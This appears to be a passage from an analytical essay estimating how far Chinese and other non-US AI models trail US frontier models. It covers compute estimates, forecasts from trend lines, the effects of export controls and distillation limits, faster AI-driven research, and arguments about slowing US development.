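Mistral's lag shows that a company can fall behind without export controls. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took roughly two months. Each of these chips does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so Mistral used the equivalent of about 9,500 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

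At 30% of their theoretical speed, Mistral's chips would have performed about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in two months. That is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a model more than a year older. A shortage of money can therefore have much the same effect as a ban on chips. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, 商傳媒 reports, while Anthropic raised about $81 billion two months later. Mistral must have started training Large 4 before the September funding, so later models will be a better test of what the new money can buy.

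But compute doesn't explain why Mistral fell behind the Chinese companies. Large 4 probably took more compute than the first stage of Kimi K3's training, roughly estimated at 4.5 to 11 × 10^24 operations, but K3 scored higher. Epoch AI's figures show a similar pattern for Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-V3. V3 came out five months after Large 2 and took about a sixth as much compute, yet its updated version scored eight points higher than Large 2. The compute estimate for Large 2 could be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the compute comparison.

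Apertus is a firmer example because its developers published its size and training data. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using all 70 billion of its parameters for each one, which works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 used, though V3 was a much stronger model and came out about eight months earlier. The Swiss developers chose a less efficient design and stricter limits on data, and they had less experience building large models.

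These comparisons suggest that compute and money explain why other countries' companies trail the US better than they explain which of those companies comes second. Chinese companies may be ahead of Mistral because they have better engineering, learn methods from each other's publications, or train on US models' outputs. Mistral's case doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but it rules out the idea that the US leads only because it keeps its best chips from its rivals.

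## Will the lag shrink, grow or stop being the right measure?

In 2026, forecasts ranged from Chinese models catching up with US models by December to never catching up. They differed mainly because forecasters extrapolated from different test scales. Forecasters also can't predict new rules or new ways of doing research by extending a trend, and both appeared that autumn.

### Forecasts from trend lines

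After Kimi K3 came out in July, scaling01 extended the US and Chinese trends on two indexes. Chinese models were projected to overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's index (ECI). On ECI, they would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview on March 7, 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced that model, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

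The answer also depends on which companies' models are included in the trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, the trend for Moonshot alone would overtake Anthropic's as early as February 2027. On the ECI, Anthropic gains 25 points a year, Z.ai 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. But scaling01 had to estimate Mythos Preview's score, and without that model Anthropic's rate falls to 18 points a year.

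Around June, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, calculated in *Prediction* how far open-weight models had trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extending that trend in a straight line brought it to zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin joked about the date and then repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag on those was flat, at just under five months. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, but on most other tests they had fallen further behind.

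That result helps explain why scaling01's two forecasts disagree. The Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to agentic tasks and coding, so a forecast of parity on it is largely a forecast about coding.

In mid-2026, Interconnects predicted, based on judgement rather than a trend line, that closed US models would clearly pull ahead. It expected Chinese open-weight companies to be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps by the end of the year, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later.

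Events have already tested some of these forecasts:

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin, trend in the lag | No lag by about December 3 | 93 days, by Raschka's count |
| Dborin, average of 18 benchmarks | A steady lag of just under five months | Not yet repeated |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Chinese lead in late 2027 | Artificial Analysis has changed the tests |
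| scaling01, ECI | Mythos Preview's level in March 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro may have reached it in October |
| Interconnects | Funding trouble in China from late 2026 | DeepSeek raised almost $16 billion in October |

Raschka happened to measure the 93-day lag on the date that Dborin had projected from a trend line. But Raschka used a different scale, and the forecast came closer on the index that Dborin had used, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was within three points of the leader in October. Harder tests, which no trend line could have predicted, then widened the gap.

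scaling01's ECI forecast may have been wrong in the other direction. On the scale that Raschka used, K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 puts within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. If K3.1 Pro also beats Mythos Preview on the ECI, the wait was six and a half months instead of eleven, shorter than anything in the 90% range. Moonshot's K3 did better on Raschka's scale than on the ECI, so only an ECI score for K3.1 Pro could confirm this.

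Older predictions also underestimated China. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects several, including one that China had "neither the resources nor any interest in competing with the US" on human-level AI. The collection can't show how common such mistakes were, because its author was looking for them. But K3 also exceeded analysts' expectations, which is a reason to be cautious about new forecasts of Chinese failure.

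### How a ceiling can look like a crossing

Scores capped at 100% cause a problem for forecasts. In a hypothetical case, Chinese models always trail US models by exactly six months. Both gain two units of ability a year, and σ, the S-shaped function from item response theory, converts ability into a percentage score.

| Time | US score | Chinese score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 27% | 23 |
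| 6 months | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| 12 months | 88% | 73% | 15 |
| 18 months | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| 24 months | 98% | 95% | 3 |

China is always six months behind, but straight lines drawn through the scores from months 6 to 18 would put it in the lead just before month 24. This is because the US models have run out of room to improve their score.

It is easy to make the same mistake with percentage gaps in the news. The gap in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* fell by three percentage points from May to June. At that rate, it would have reached zero in August. In October, China Daily still put the gap at around 3%, though the two figures may not be comparable.

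scaling01 avoided this trap by fitting S-shaped curves. Two such curves with the same ceiling and the same steepness never cross, so the crossing in late 2027 depends on a steeper Chinese curve. scaling01 also removed the effect of the ceiling by converting each score s to log(s / (100 − s)). Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher top speeds than the US companies. The ceiling therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the index's emphasis on coding and agents probably matters more. It is also risky to assume that companies will keep improving at their fastest recent rate for another year.

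### Chips and access to US models

In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed that month's target for releasing GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on US companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new US rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) calculates that Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027.

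The people behind these reports are anonymous, and US restrictions are a convenient excuse for a late model. Z.ai was also still releasing models, and that same week launched GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models three or four times as large.

The next day, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a US model from September 1, 2026, so the lag would reach nine months if no better Chinese model came out before June 2027. That is possible, but it would require every leading Chinese company to be late. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found that the gap between Chinese companies had become much narrower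 than the gap between China and the US, so if Moonshot is late, a rival may well release a better model instead. Nine months would be well within the range that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025.

Rented chips make up 36% of China's compute by ChinaTalk's count, and the compute formula suggests that losing all of them would add only about two months to the country's overall lag. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is gloomier, and individual companies could suffer far more. KIberblick cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial for developing Kimi K3. If so, rented chips matter more for building new models than ChinaTalk thought.

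China could also let in the H200s held up in Hong Kong. Each does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so together they would add a fifth to China's compute and, by the same formula, shorten the lag by about a month.

China's long-term answer to its chip shortage is to make its own chips, but domestic supply is growing from a low base. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Chinese chipmakers still "can't get the volume", the consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent, because US restrictions also cover the equipment for making chips.

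If US compute grew 2.5-fold a year and China's only 1.5-fold, the lag would grow by two and a half months every year under the formula. Huawei chips can still help indirectly. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on them when serving users, which leaves more Nvidia chips free for training. US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells.

The effect of the limits on distillation is harder to predict. Interconnects predicted that the limits would not decide the balance between the two sides, and Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro after the defences tightened supports that view. The GLM-5.5 delay is evidence against it, but it involves only one model, and the source gave distillation as only part of the reason. Even with the limits, followers will be able to see which new products work.

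### A fixed lag when progress speeds up

If Chinese models stay the same number of months behind while US models improve faster, the gap in ability grows. It equals the leader's speed multiplied by the lag:

gap = v × L

The gap in points is the leader's yearly progress multiplied by the lag in years. If the leader gains 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag means a gap of 7 points. At 28 points a year, the same lag means a gap of 14 points. The rate of improvement in Epoch AI's top scores nearly doubled around the time that reasoning models arrived.

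The length of the tasks that a model can complete makes the difference easier to picture. scaling01 estimates that for leading models in software engineering, this length doubles about every four months. Suppose a Chinese model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person eight hours, and it is six months behind:

| Time for task length to double | Tasks that the best US model can manage |
|---|---|
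| 8 months | 13 hours |
| 4 months | 23 hours |
| 2 months | 64 hours |

If the gap stayed at 8 points while US progress doubled to 28 points a year, the lag would fall from seven months to about three and a half.

### AI that speeds up AI research

US progress may already have sped up this much. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

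Lifland and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expect that an AI researcher good enough to replace the world's best human team will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain and covers one company.

Faster research doesn't have to change the lag in months. If a model of a given ability speeds up research equally in both countries, Chinese companies will get the same boost when their own models reach that level. They would stay six months behind, but the gap in ability would grow. They may get some of the boost earlier by using commercially available US models.

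But AI researchers need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If their models were equally good, Anthropic could run many more AI researchers. If that advantage is large enough, US companies will speed up more than Chinese ones.

Take an extreme case, in which US progress doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year while Chinese progress stays at 14:

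| Months after the US speeds up | US lead in points | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 months |
| 6 | 14 | 6 months |
| 12 | 21 | 9 months |
| 24 | 35 | 15 months |

For the first six months, the lag doesn't change, because Chinese models are still reaching levels that US models reached at the old speed. Meanwhile, the lead in points doubles. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dates the acceleration to roughly summer 2026. With a lag of three to six months, the acceleration would only just have begun to affect the backward-looking figures by that December.

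Chinese companies want to automate research too. Z.ai says it wants its next model to be "fully self-training" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Chip supply will probably limit them more than lack of interest.

### If US companies slow down

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, concluded that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. In principle, a slowdown would let China catch up. How much it would catch up depends on how much Chinese companies rely on US progress. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) treats that question as more important than the current lag. It separates what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what China gets from the US, including smuggled chips, distilled answers and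 help from US models.

If US companies slow down, how soon China catches up could depend heavily on how much of its progress relies on theirs. Suppose China is 7 points behind, both countries gain 14 points a year, and US companies then halve their speed. If China keeps its old speed, it draws level in one year. If half of China's progress depends on US progress and slows down with it, China gains 10.5 points a year and needs two years.

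*America First*, an August 2026 essay, argues that slowing down US companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The argument relies on one researcher's rough estimate of where Kimi K3's abilities came from, and nobody knows the real breakdown.

The AI Futures Project thinks the present US lead is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". The project therefore wants US companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the project thinks US companies should continue "as slowly as possible without losing to China", and the US should try to slow China down. A rough estimate of the lag is enough for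 this argument, since three months and nine months are both far too short.

The lag looks more likely to grow than shrink in the first half of 2027. Two leading Chinese companies expect delays, and US research seems to be speeding up. Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is too short to offset this, but its pause on releases could keep a growing lag from showing in public rankings.

### When a single lag would mean little

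An average lag becomes less useful as the lags in different subjects diverge, as they already had in Dborin's 18 benchmarks. If the lag disappeared in coding but grew to a year in research mathematics, an average of six months would describe neither. And if a Chinese model took a lasting lead in some subject, there would be no earlier US model from which to measure a lag.

The lag would also be harder to measure if US companies used their best models only for their own research. A lag based on public releases would then mostly reflect the companies' release policy. Outside testers would need access to private models in both the US and China to measure the gap in capability.

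Even if the lag were correctly measured as zero, one country could get much more work out of its models than another. scaling01 points out that the number and speed of a country's chips determine how many copies of a model it can run, and how fast.

China and the US may also want AI to do different work. Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers give priority to using AI throughout the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such applications are where China is most likely to dominate, because it is already better at most advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure. China's best model could then trail the best US model by nine months while more factories use AI in China than in the US.
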